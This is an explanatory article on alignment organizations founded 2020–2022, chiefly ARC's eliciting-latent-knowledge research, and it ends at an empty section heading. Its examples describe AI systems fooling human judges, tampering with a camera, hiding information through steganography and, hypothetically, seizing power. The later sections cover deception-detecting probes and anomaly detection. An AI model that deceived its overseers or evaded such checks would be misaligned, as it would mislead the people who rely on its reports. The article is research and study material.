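# Alignment research organizations founded between 2020 and 2022

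## Alignment research in 2020 and why new organizations were founded

Alignment research studies how to get an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. In early 2020, two nonprofits, two university centres and the safety teams of two companies did most of the work. By the end of 2022, many new organizations had joined them. The larger ones were the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Redwood Research, Anthropic, Conjecture, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety. Their founders belonged to overlapping circles and mostly chose to study large language models, but they differed over how to study them and who should fund the work.

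### Language models and how developers train them

A large language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with up to billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. To produce text, a program picks a word or fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

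Developers first set the adjustable numbers by pretraining. They feed the network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the numbers so that the fragment that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The network learns to imitate human writing, including its errors. In 2021 researchers at Oxford and OpenAI asked several models questions that touch on popular misconceptions, and the larger models repeated the misconceptions more often than the smaller ones. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as several thousand examples of good answers.

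Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a kind of fine-tuning that trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers show raters two outputs, A and B, for the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train another network, the reward model, to give every output a score r, so that the quantity

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

comes close to the probability that a rater picks A. Equal scores give one half; a lead of two points for A gives about 88 percent. After that the language model writes fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They need it because the reward model only approximates the raters' taste, and hard enough optimization against it turns up outputs that score well and that people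 dislike.

TIME describes the researcher Paul Christiano as one of the principal architects of RLHF. In 2017 he joined OpenAI, the San Francisco company where much of this work took place. In 2020 a team there used RLHF to train a model that summarized Reddit posts and news articles, and its summaries were on average better than human-written ones. The model also learned the raters' preference for longer summaries. That is harmless in a summary, but RLHF optimizes for approval, and when raters cannot check an answer, a convincing wrong answer may earn as much approval as a right one.

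This is why researchers who had helped develop RLHF did not regard it as a solution. *ARC*, a fundraising page for the organization Christiano later founded, describes the worry that what a model is "trying" to do is difficult to understand or control, and that a powerful model trying to deceive people could do harm. The page uses the term "intent alignment" for the goal of training models to be helpful and honest instead.

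### Who did alignment research in early 2020

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley was the oldest alignment research group and the largest of those that worked only on alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded it in 2000. Its researchers worked mainly on the mathematics of agents, including what it means for a system to have goals or to reason about other agents that it builds. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. CHAI studied how a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning.

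Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford treated AI as one of several threats to human survival, and its staff wrote more on strategy and governance than on engineering. Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit that Andreas Stuhlmüller started in 2018, tested whether people could answer or check a hard question by breaking it into pieces small enough to judge separately.

Companies also did alignment research. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that Christiano and Dario Amodei helped start the safety group at OpenAI. Besides RLHF, OpenAI's researchers worked on debate, in which two opponents argue before a judge who knows less than they do, and on explaining the internal computations of neural networks. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, studied how systems exploit badly specified goals, and how to keep them from tampering with their own reward or causing damage while pursuing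 a goal.

Much of this work was purely theoretical, and much of the rest used toy environments such as grids, simple games and small simulations. Researchers fully understood these environments, but they could not ask a program moving around a grid to explain itself, or observe it flattering the person who rated it.

### What changed

In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, the most powerful language model yet. Soon afterwards it released its first commercial product, an interface that let outside customers send the model ordinary written instructions. OpenAI (2020) listed both among the year's main events. GPT-3 could take on a new task after a few examples in the prompt, so researchers could use one system for experiments on honesty, following instructions and much else.

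It also showed researchers a kind of alignment failure they had mostly had to imagine. OpenAI's 2021 code-writing model could write good programs, but when a prompt contained poor code, it tended to continue with more poor code instead of using its ability to help the user. Further pretraining would not obviously fix this, because pretraining rewards continuations that match the preceding text.

The new models led Ought, which already had a research programme, to change course. In 2019 it had tested its ideas by having people judge short arguments about film reviews, split into small steps. During 2020 it stopped these experiments and began to build a research assistant on GPT-3. The founders of the new organizations disagreed about whether lessons from such models would apply to systems more capable than their overseers.

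The staff for new organizations came in large part from OpenAI. On 29 December 2020, the company announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set the direction of research jointly with Ilya Sutskever. It said that "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project with him, which would probably focus less on products and more on research. This project became Anthropic. The departures were a small share of OpenAI's staff, but by some contemporary accounts they included most of its safety group. Christiano also left OpenAI at the end of January 2021.

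In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session he held on 30 April and 1 May 2021, Christiano wrote that it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he left OpenAI when the others did, though several real coincidences played a part. He said he left mainly because he wanted to return to theoretical work, and would probably have gone sooner if Geoffrey Irving's departure had not left him in charge of the alignment team. Many of the people he talked to at OpenAI had also left, so he had less to gain by staying, and the resulting reshuffle of safety work made it feel like a good time to change the team's management. He spoke only for himself, and he still recommended OpenAI as a place for applied alignment work, which continued there under Jan Leike.

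Neither account describes a quarrel, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because both come from people who had good reason to part politely.

The new organizations also drew people from outside OpenAI. In December 2020 MIRI announced that its leaders were disappointed with the research programme it had begun in 2017, and most of its engineers left over the following months. Buck Shlegeris, one of the founders of Redwood, had worked at MIRI. Adam Gleave of FAR AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety came from doctoral study at Berkeley, and most of Conjecture's founders came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that trained openly available language models. Departures from OpenAI led directly to the founding of ARC and Anthropic. They played a smaller part in the other organizations, though Christiano sat on Redwood's first board, and Daniel Ziegler, who had led an early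 OpenAI paper on tuning language models to human preferences, was on Redwood's staff by 2022.

New organizations also needed money, and in 2021 philanthropists who worried about the long-term risks of AI had more to give than the existing groups could easily spend. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* show that Redwood received $13.9 million in contributions in 2021 and had not spent most of it by the end of the year. MIRI, CHAI and Ought together had spent about $10.4 million in all of 2020. A group with a plausible plan and a few respected researchers could therefore start at a size that older organizations had taken years to reach.

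### Where the founders disagreed

Christiano left a company with large models to do theoretical work with pen and paper, which was unusual at the time. He thought it about as likely as not that someone could devise an algorithm for aligning powerful systems that looks, on paper, like it should just work. He said most people around him were much less hopeful but were glad for him to try. If he was right, a very small team of theorists might solve the problem.

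He still saw value in experiments, and gave two reasons for wanting strong teams to apply the best known methods to the most advanced models. First, alignment might fail because people do a poor job under pressure, rather than because the problem is especially hard, and practice would help with that. Second, if the problem does need big new ideas, somebody must be able to test them and put them to use. So the dispute was more about whether theory or experiment lacked people than about whether both have value. Redwood chose practical work on real models. Conjecture (2022) announced itself as a London startup that would do both conceptual and applied research and host independent researchers.

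Conjecture also argued most plainly for being a company. Its founders said that a business with products can raise investment quickly, and that the more investors it attracts, the more freely it can choose those who support its mission. They kept complete control of the firm. Nonprofits have to satisfy donors rather than shareholders, and contributions made up practically all of Redwood's revenue in 2021. Its filing for that year lists five officers: its three founders, Christiano as secretary, and Holden Karnofsky as treasurer. Karnofsky was also a head of Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Anthropic chose a form between a nonprofit and an ordinary company, the public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose.

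Whether to train their own large models was a sharper question for these organizations, because doing so could make AI more dangerous. Anthropic trained its own, and Conjecture planned to train and study advanced models without "pushing the capabilities frontier". Researchers who own a model can inspect its internal workings and change its training, which customers of GPT-3 could not do. But they also risk speeding up the technology they fear. When someone asked Christiano how his research might have harmed the world, he said that alignment techniques could hasten dangerous AI, either because developers need them to build anything useful or because they look profitable. He put this last in a list ordered roughly from more to less plausible. He reasoned that even someone working full-time to advance AI would be a small part of that effort, while he was a much larger part of the work on alignment.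 A participant replied that people who are right about AI where most of the field is wrong might speed it up disproportionately. That objection applies somewhat to a theorist, but much more to a company that builds frontier models.

The founders also had to decide what to publish. MIRI already kept its research private by default, and Conjecture adopted the same rule, with an internal review of anything it planned to share. Conjecture was concerned about infohazards, which are findings that could do harm if they spread, such as a discovery about how models work that also helps others build stronger ones. Secrecy also hurts the field, because outsiders can't check the work or learn from its failure. When MIRI gave up its 2017 programme, few people elsewhere could say what had gone wrong.

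### When the organizations began

Sources give different founding dates for some of these organizations because they date different events. *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) is dated 27 April 2021, while the copy on the Alignment Forum is dated 26 April. Both are announcement dates, and Christiano had already been planning the organization for some months. Conjecture announced itself on 8 April 2022, but in an anniversary post of 15 February 2024 it said it had begun two years earlier.

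Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, an entry in a directory of American nonprofits, dates the center's formation to April 2022 without specifying the legal step. The Center for AI Safety's terms of use (2025) confirm that it falls under 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, but do not show when it formed. Redwood's tax filings begin with 2021 and do not show when it incorporated.

| Organization | Date | What the date marks | Place | Founders | Legal form |
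|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Founding year | San Francisco | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff | Public benefit corporation |
| Alignment Research Center | 26–27 April 2021 | Announcement | Berkeley | Paul Christiano | Nonprofit |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | First public research and first tax filing | Berkeley | Nate Thomas, Bill Zito, Buck Shlegeris | Nonprofit, 501(c)(3) |
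| Conjecture | February 2022; 8 April 2022 | Approximate start of work; announcement | London | Connor Leahy, Sid Black, Gabriel Alfour | For-profit company |
| Center for AI Safety | April 2022 | Formation, legal step unspecified | San Francisco | Dan Hendrycks, Oliver Zhang | Nonprofit, 501(c)(3) |
| FAR AI | July 2022 | Start of work | Berkeley | Adam Gleave, Karl Berzins | Nonprofit |

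## The Alignment Research Center and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

When Christiano announced ARC in April 2021, he wrote that he was working alone on the theory of intent alignment and had not yet decided how to hire. He thought there was a good chance that the work would bring large improvements within a few years, and a good chance that leading laboratories would adopt them.

The Alignment Research Center's staff grew slowly. *ARC is hiring!*, a notice for its early 2022 hiring round, lists two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu. ARC wanted to hire one or two more, at $150,000 to $400,000 a year, and did not require a research background. It mainly wanted people who were excited about proposing algorithms and finding cases where those algorithms fail.

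ARC's founding thesis was that an alignment strategy should keep working however far developers scale up machine learning and however the resulting models work inside. Engineers usually test a method on the systems they have and repair it when it breaks. Christiano feared that a method developed this way could fail soon after models surpassed people, leaving little time to find another. In his March 2021 essay *My research methodology*, he guessed there was a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible story ending in egregious misalignment. If the search failed, he expected to find simple situations in which misalignment seemed inevitable.

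In December 2021 ARC applied this standard to a single problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get a model to report what it knows when human judges cannot check the answer, a problem people in the field call ELK. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy. Other researchers had raised similar problems over the previous ten years. In *ARC's first technical report*, the short post that introduced the work, ARC claimed only to offer many possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem is hard.

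### The vault and the camera

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem by imagining a vault that holds a diamond. The vault has a camera and many moving parts. Its owner does not know how to operate the parts well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI operates them.

The AI's main component is a neural network called the predictor. Given what the camera has recorded so far and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts the video that the camera would record next. A search program runs the predictor on many sequences. People watch some of the predicted videos and judge how good the outcome looks, and another model learns to imitate their judgements so that the search can cover far more sequences than people could watch. The vault then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best.

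People cannot follow most of these sequences, so they judge the video alone. A plan that leaves only a picture of the diamond in front of the camera looks as good to them as a plan that keeps the thief out. The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible, but they do not want to depend on it. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat any number of cameras, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is in an unstable position.

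If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the thief has put up a picture, its computation must include information about the picture. Information that a model uses but does not output is called latent knowledge. Developers could attach a second output to the network, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Before approving a plan, a judge would ask the reporter whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the reporter honestly answers no, the judge can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

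### Why easy questions are not enough

The natural first attempt is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer. Developers could put a weak AI in charge of the vault, so that any tampering is obvious on the video, and have people label thousands of cases. They would adjust the reporter until its answers matched the labels and hope that it stayed honest in harder cases. This might well work, because the predictor already has to model the scene, and reading the answer from that model may be the simplest strategy for the reporter.

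To show how it could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net consists of variables, arrows that show which variables depend on which, and the probabilities that govern each dependence. Inference means using the known values of some variables to calculate probabilities for the others. A person's net might contain the variable "where the diamond is", with values such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag". The predictor's net might lack that variable and instead have one for each point in space, whose value is what occupies that point.

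A reporter could use the predictor's net as its developers intend, going through the points in space to find the diamond and reporting its location in human terms. ARC calls this reporter the direct translator. A reporter could also ignore almost everything in the net except the actions and the video, work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and give that as its answer. ARC calls this one the human simulator.

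The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a training set of 10,000 cases that people labelled correctly and one later case that people cannot check.

| Invented case | True answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 training cases, all checkable on the video | Known to the people who label them | 10,000 correct | 10,000 correct |
| One later case: a thief has taken the diamond and the camera shows a picture of it | The diamond is gone | "Gone" | "On the pedestal" |

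Developers train a network by gradient descent, adjusting its parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's answers are from the labels. Both reporters have a loss of zero on the 10,000 cases, so the labels give no reason to prefer the honest one, and nobody can say in advance which one gradient descent would find.

Mistakes in the labels make this worse. If people had mislabelled 20 of the 10,000 cases, the human simulator would copy the mistakes and match every label, while the direct translator would match only 9,980, so training would favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such errors aside because the strategy can fail without them. If it fails, the owner faces the original problem again, because the search can get a good rating by fooling people.

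### The builder and the breaker

ARC treats this kind of reasoning as a game between a builder and a breaker, and one researcher can play both parts. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder can then argue that the breaker's world makes no sense, or that training would find the good reporter after all. The breaker has to find another world if this argument succeeds, and the builder needs another strategy if it fails.

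A breaker must describe a world in which the failure is plain, but does not have to show that this world is likely. The question must concern something concrete, such as whether a diamond is in a room. The model must understand the words, and it must deny an event while correctly predicting the event's visible effects. These conditions prevent arguments about borderline cases.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are much messier than Bayes nets. But they argue that a strategy meant to work however models reason must also work for a model that reasons with a Bayes net, and they see no reason why a messier predictor would make honesty easier to train. They also found that similar counterexamples applied to the other simple cases they tried.

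### Better judges

Some proposed fixes try to produce labels that a human simulator would get wrong. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then writes the labels. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, the operator might exploit number 9 while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer then gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

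The breaker replies with a better simulator, which imitates a person who checks all hundred. This simulator agrees with the operator's labels, since the operator can only use tricks that a person can understand. But it would still miss an attack that relied on a transistor effect that no one knows about.

Developers could then give the operator AI assistants to teach people the missing science. The assistants might themselves mislead people, and researchers have proposed methods to prevent this, such as debate or amplification, which breaks a hard task into pieces small enough to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work. Even so, gradient descent can produce an accurate predictor without anyone understanding it, and explaining what the predictor has learned may take far more computation than training it. Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's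 program for predicting protein shapes. A future version that also explained why each protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train.

ARC wants a solution that adds little to the cost of training an unsafe system, because otherwise somebody may build the unsafe one. Within that budget, the assistants might not be able to teach people everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulates the best-informed person the developers can afford would then answer every training question correctly but still miss some tampering.

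A more speculative proposal, imitative generalization, skips the teaching and searches directly for the change to a person's picture of the world that would make their predictions most accurate. But the most accurate picture may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a thief, so a person who adopted it could predict the video and still be unable to answer the question. ARC calls the task of matching a model's concepts to human ones ontology identification, and devotes most of the remaining argument to it.

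### Penalties on the bad reporter

Since the two reporters can give identical answers in training, another approach is to look at how they arrive at them. Developers add a penalty for some feature of the reporter r and train it to minimize

L(r) + λ · C(r),

where L(r) is its loss on the labels, C(r) measures the feature, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. When both reporters have the same loss, the one with the smaller C wins. The builder needs a C that is smaller for the direct translator in every case.

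Complexity is a plausible thing to penalize. A human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning, whereas a translator only needs something like a dictionary. But the human model has a fixed size, and the predictor can keep growing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the simulator takes 1,000 units to describe regardless of the predictor. The translator takes 200 units for a small predictor, but 5,000 for a large one that represents the room as atoms and fields and needs a long calculation to locate anything a person would call a diamond. The penalty then selects the translator for the small predictor and the simulator for the large one.

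Christiano and colleagues found a penalty on computation time harder to defeat. The simulator has to carry out inference in the human net for each question, while the translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, and this advantage in speed may increase as the predictor grows. For a counterexample, the breaker assumes that the training cases require only easy inference in the human net. As the predictor grows, the simulator's running time then stays fixed while the translator has to consult more variables. Some cases require very hard inference, such as working out what an encrypted message says, but they could be too hard for both reporters and so give the translator no advantage. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of training cases would favor the translator, and they left the question open.

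Developers could also penalize a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late, the last of which is the predicted video. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later tears. A translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, but a simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether people will see the tear.

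The breaker responds by imagining a more careful thief, who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft may or may not happen. A bad reporter can say the diamond is safe as soon as it establishes either that this is true or that people will believe it. It finishes before the honest reporter, and its answer is wrong if the theft goes ahead.

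Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing a reporter that works with many different predictors. A simulator could work with many because it only needs to find the video, while a translator depends on the exact layout of one predictor. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by memorizing its own predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. Memorizing the predictor is easy if it is simple to describe, as a huge simulation based on a few physical laws would be.

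Christiano and colleagues had more hope for checking a reporter's answers across many inputs. A simulator may report tampering in one case and deny it in a nearly identical case where the evidence is out of view, and people could notice the pattern. To avoid this, a bad reporter would have to keep all its answers consistent, which might take more work than answering honestly. The researchers suspected that some way to cheat would take little work, but they called their argument for this far from watertight.

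None of the penalties met ARC's standard. Christiano and his coauthors still became more hopeful, because several penalties defeated the simplest version of the human simulator and forced the breaker to invent more elaborate ones. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year that would change ARC's picture of the problem. He and his coauthors were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. No worst-case solution has appeared. During 2022, ARC's theoretical work moved to heuristic arguments, which are estimates that fall short of proof.

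### The prize contest

ARC invited outsiders to play the builder in January and February 2022 and received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

ARC awarded prizes to proposals that got past every counterexample it had listed, then published a new counterexample to each family of them, so a prize did not mean that a proposal worked. ARC also admitted that its standards were inconsistent between the two halves of the contest, which makes the awards a poor guide to which ideas were best.

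The most popular prizewinning idea was to reward a reporter when its answers help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should be useful for this, while a simulator's answers add nothing to what the video already shows. Carl Shulman, Holden Karnofsky and a team of Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar were among those who submitted versions of it. But a reporter might learn to hide information in the wording of its answers, which is called steganography. Developers can strip out the wording, and the better entries did something like this. The reporter could still encode the information in its answers to questions that people are unsure about, including whether any tampering has occurred.

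Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal to penalize abrupt changes in answers when the world has hardly changed. Suppose a thief repeatedly raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The world hardly changes between the ninth and tenth attempts, so a translator's answers would hardly change either, but a simulator's answer would jump from "stolen" to "safe". To apply the penalty, developers would need to measure how much the world has changed, and the natural measure is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. That measure would be unreliable if the predictor stored its picture of the world as sentences, because inserting the word "not" would change its state only slightly even when the world had changed a lot.

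Other entrants, including Beth Barnes, who went on to lead ARC's evaluations of models, and Nate Thomas of Redwood, proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. With a weak predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer, and each later reporter would then need only a small update to stay honest. ARC remarks that many machine learning researchers are optimistic for much the same reason, since they expect a system that learns honesty early to keep it. In the counterexample, a predictor acquires a completely new way of making predictions and gives it a little weight at first. To stay honest, the reporter would need a large new part all at once, and adding a human simulator for that part might be easier.

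The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC. Several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the proposals converged more than it had expected. This is some evidence that ARC had not overlooked an easy solution. Since most people had only weeks to work on the problem, it is little evidence about whether a hard one exists.

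The contest also spread ARC's way of working. ELK became a common topic among alignment researchers in Berkeley that winter, and some went on weekend retreats to work on it. For many newcomers, it was their first attempt at theoretical research.

### Objections and replies

Some readers thought it strange to discard a proposal because of one imaginable failure. A method that would work in nineteen of twenty plausible worlds still loses ARC's game, although using it could greatly reduce the danger. These critics would rank proposals by how much each one reduces risk.

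Christiano and colleagues reply that nobody may be able to tell whether they face the worst case until it is too late. A method that depends on people outwitting the AI could work in every test and then fail once they no longer can. They also think the strict standard makes research faster, because two people can reject many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. Even a failed search would give developers a list of failures to watch for and some partial remedies. In practice, they would combine several of the penalties they had rejected. This is a good defence of having some researchers work on the worst case, but it does not show that the standard is attainable. Christiano himself estimated even odds that it is not.

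Another objection is that the problem may be ill-posed, because nobody, including ARC, has formally defined what it means for a neural network to know something. Christiano and colleagues argue that they do not need a definition yet, because every strategy so far fails in cases where the model's knowledge is not in serious doubt. For example, a model that predicts the diamond will be replaced by a convincing fake has the relevant information on any reasonable account. They would consider it progress to find a strategy whose failures were open to debate. This reply works for the diamond example but helps less with a model whose concepts do not match human ones, because people may be unable to say whether such a model "has" the fact in question. Christiano and colleagues consider messy mismatches of this sort the most worrying kind.

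Many readers also could not see what a solution would be for. ARC had sketched a plan using a deliberately silly example, in which developers train an AI to bake delicious cakes and it ends up seizing power and forcing everyone to give its cakes top marks. To avoid this, developers would try to extract the AI's knowledge of the world without training an AI that wants high marks. They would use a solution to ELK to translate that knowledge into human terms, so that people could tell which predicted futures leave them safe. They would then train a new AI on those people's scores. ARC believed that the translation step held much of the difficulty, but the other steps were only rough ideas. The new AI might also behave well in training and badly afterwards, and ARC only hoped that similar techniques would help with this.

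The computer scientist Nate Soares, who led MIRI, doubted that ARC was working on the hardest part of alignment. His *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022) described a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's capabilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. A reporter that had been honest until then might fail at that point. Christiano replied that this meant either that ARC might not solve ELK or that a model may acquire knowledge by means other than gradient descent, which a reporter would also have to follow. He found the argument too vague to explain why the problem was hard. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* had already conceded part of the point. It treated a system that does its own learning or pursues its own goals as a separate difficulty, and it left open whether ontology identification made up 50 percent or 5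 percent of what remained.

### Testing for latent knowledge in real models

Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt published the best-known early experiment on the problem, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, in December 2022. They used a probe, a small classifier applied to a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. Researchers normally train a probe on examples that people have labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues used no labels, so there were no human answers for a simulator to copy.

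They took a yes-or-no question and wrote it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the model's activations for both versions and adjusted them so that the probe could not simply detect which word was present. The probe then gave each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and they trained it to minimize

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

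The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second discourages the probe from assigning a probability of one half to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 for both gives 1.45.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the researchers wrote prompts that led a model to give wrong answers. This showed that a model's activations can contain a correct answer that its output does not.

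The result falls well short of a solution to ELK, because many things besides the truth satisfy the formula. A person who is sure that the diamond is safe also gives "safe" and "not safe" probabilities that add up to one, so a probe that found the human simulator's answers would score just as well. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the formula. When they added irrelevant words to the questions at random, the probe sometimes learned to detect which word was there instead of which answer was correct.

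Other researchers returned to probes trained on labels and tested how far they generalize. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, a 2023 paper, describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the models' middle layers usually still recovered the correct answer. The best method closed 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, measured by how reliably a probe ranks true statements above false ones. On questions harder than those in its training set, it closed 75 percent. This is encouraging evidence against the view that a probe will simply follow a model's output. But the researchers had planted the errors themselves, and the models still had to answer correctly when "Bob" was absent, so training favored keeping the truth in their activations.

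Tests in 2025 used more realistic deception. Apollo Research, a London organization that evaluates AI systems, trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tried them on cases such as a model concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses. Apollo still judged the probes inadequate as a robust defence. Later that year Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published *Liars' Bench*, a larger collection of lies from four openly available models. The detectors they tested, which included probes, systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially those that nobody could identify from the transcript alone.

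Those cases are the closest to the vault scenario. In all these experiments, the researchers had to know the right answers to score the probes, so none could test a model with knowledge its examiners lacked. When Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, he wrote that if a model fails, people have no way to tell from its activations that something has gone wrong. Probes have caught planted errors and staged deceptions, so his claim is too strong for those cases, but no experiment has yet shown it to be wrong about failures that nobody has anticipated.

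## The Alignment Research Center's theoretical work after the 2021 report

Checking a model's answers cannot separate an honest reporter from a human simulator, so during 2022 ARC turned to the computation that produces the answers. The predicted video may show a diamond because there is one in the vault, or because a thief has put up a picture of one. If developers had a computer-usable explanation of the normal cases, they might notice that it fails to cover the theft, even if no person understood the explanation.

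The strictest kind of explanation is a mathematical proof, but ARC expected proofs about large neural networks to be impossible. So it looked for a weaker kind of explanation that would still depend on how the network works.

### Heuristic arguments

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from how mathematicians guess at what they cannot prove. Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If the primality of x is independent of the primality of x + 2, both numbers are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)² for x near N. That is roughly one pair in 100 near 10,000, and the expected number of twin primes grows without limit as larger numbers are included.

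Such an estimate can be revised. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 percent. Sometimes a correction overturns the answer. By the same reasoning, there would be infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1, but one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

The presumption of independence is the rule behind these guesses: without evidence that two quantities X and Y are related, estimate the average of their product, E[XY], as E[X] × E[Y]. Suppose, with invented numbers, that X is 1 when one part of a network is active and 0 otherwise, that Y does the same for another part, and that each part is active on 10 percent of inputs. The first estimate is that both are active on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 percent, of inputs. Then somebody examines the network and shows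 that both parts read the same earlier signal, which gives them a covariance of 0.04. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y) = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

The estimate rises to 5 percent.

A heuristic estimator is a program that would do this in general. It takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and outputs a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a complete proof, an estimator always returns a number and revises it with each new argument.

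Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have. For instance, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and it should never contradict a proof it has been given. They knew of no estimator with all six. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, tracks averages, covariances and correlations among larger groups of variables through a calculation, and sets the ones it does not track to zero. This can produce impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z is 0.9, and that of X with Z is untracked. The method then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, although a square cannot be negative. This case is easy to fix by guessing 0.81 for the missing covariance, but the researchers had no computationally practical fix for more complicated cases.

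The center's researchers also showed that valid arguments can make an estimate worse. If someone estimating a sum of a thousand terms is shown only the positive ones, the estimate drifts upwards even though each value shown is correct. This matters if the arguments come from a system with an interest in the result.

The programme also depends on a belief that surprising regularities have reasons, which ARC calls the no-coincidence principle. For example, a simple heuristic argument predicts that the equation a³ + b³ = c³ has solutions in positive whole numbers, including about one with a and b up to 100, but it has none. The reason is that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. ARC conjectures that whenever a simple estimate is badly wrong, some argument of this kind explains why. A follow-up paper, *Towards a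 Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC hoped to apply these explanations to ELK through mechanistic anomaly detection, flagging outputs whose causes differ from those that explained the training data. Developers would first collect cases where they were confident that the diamond was safe. An algorithm would then find an explanation of why the predictor shows a diamond in those cases. For each new plan, the developers would check whether the same explanation accounts for the diamond in the predicted video. If the diamond appears because of a picture in front of the camera, the explanation would not apply, and they would reject the plan. This method would not require training a reporter to answer questions about the diamond, so there would be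 no risk of training a human simulator instead.

The method would have to ignore harmless changes. If the owner replaces the camera, the video shows the diamond for a slightly different reason, and a detector that flags every such change is useless. The method therefore needs a definition of when two reasons count as the same. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the agenda in 2026, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The researcher could not say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the idea is "mostly on the back burner".

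### Estimating very rare events

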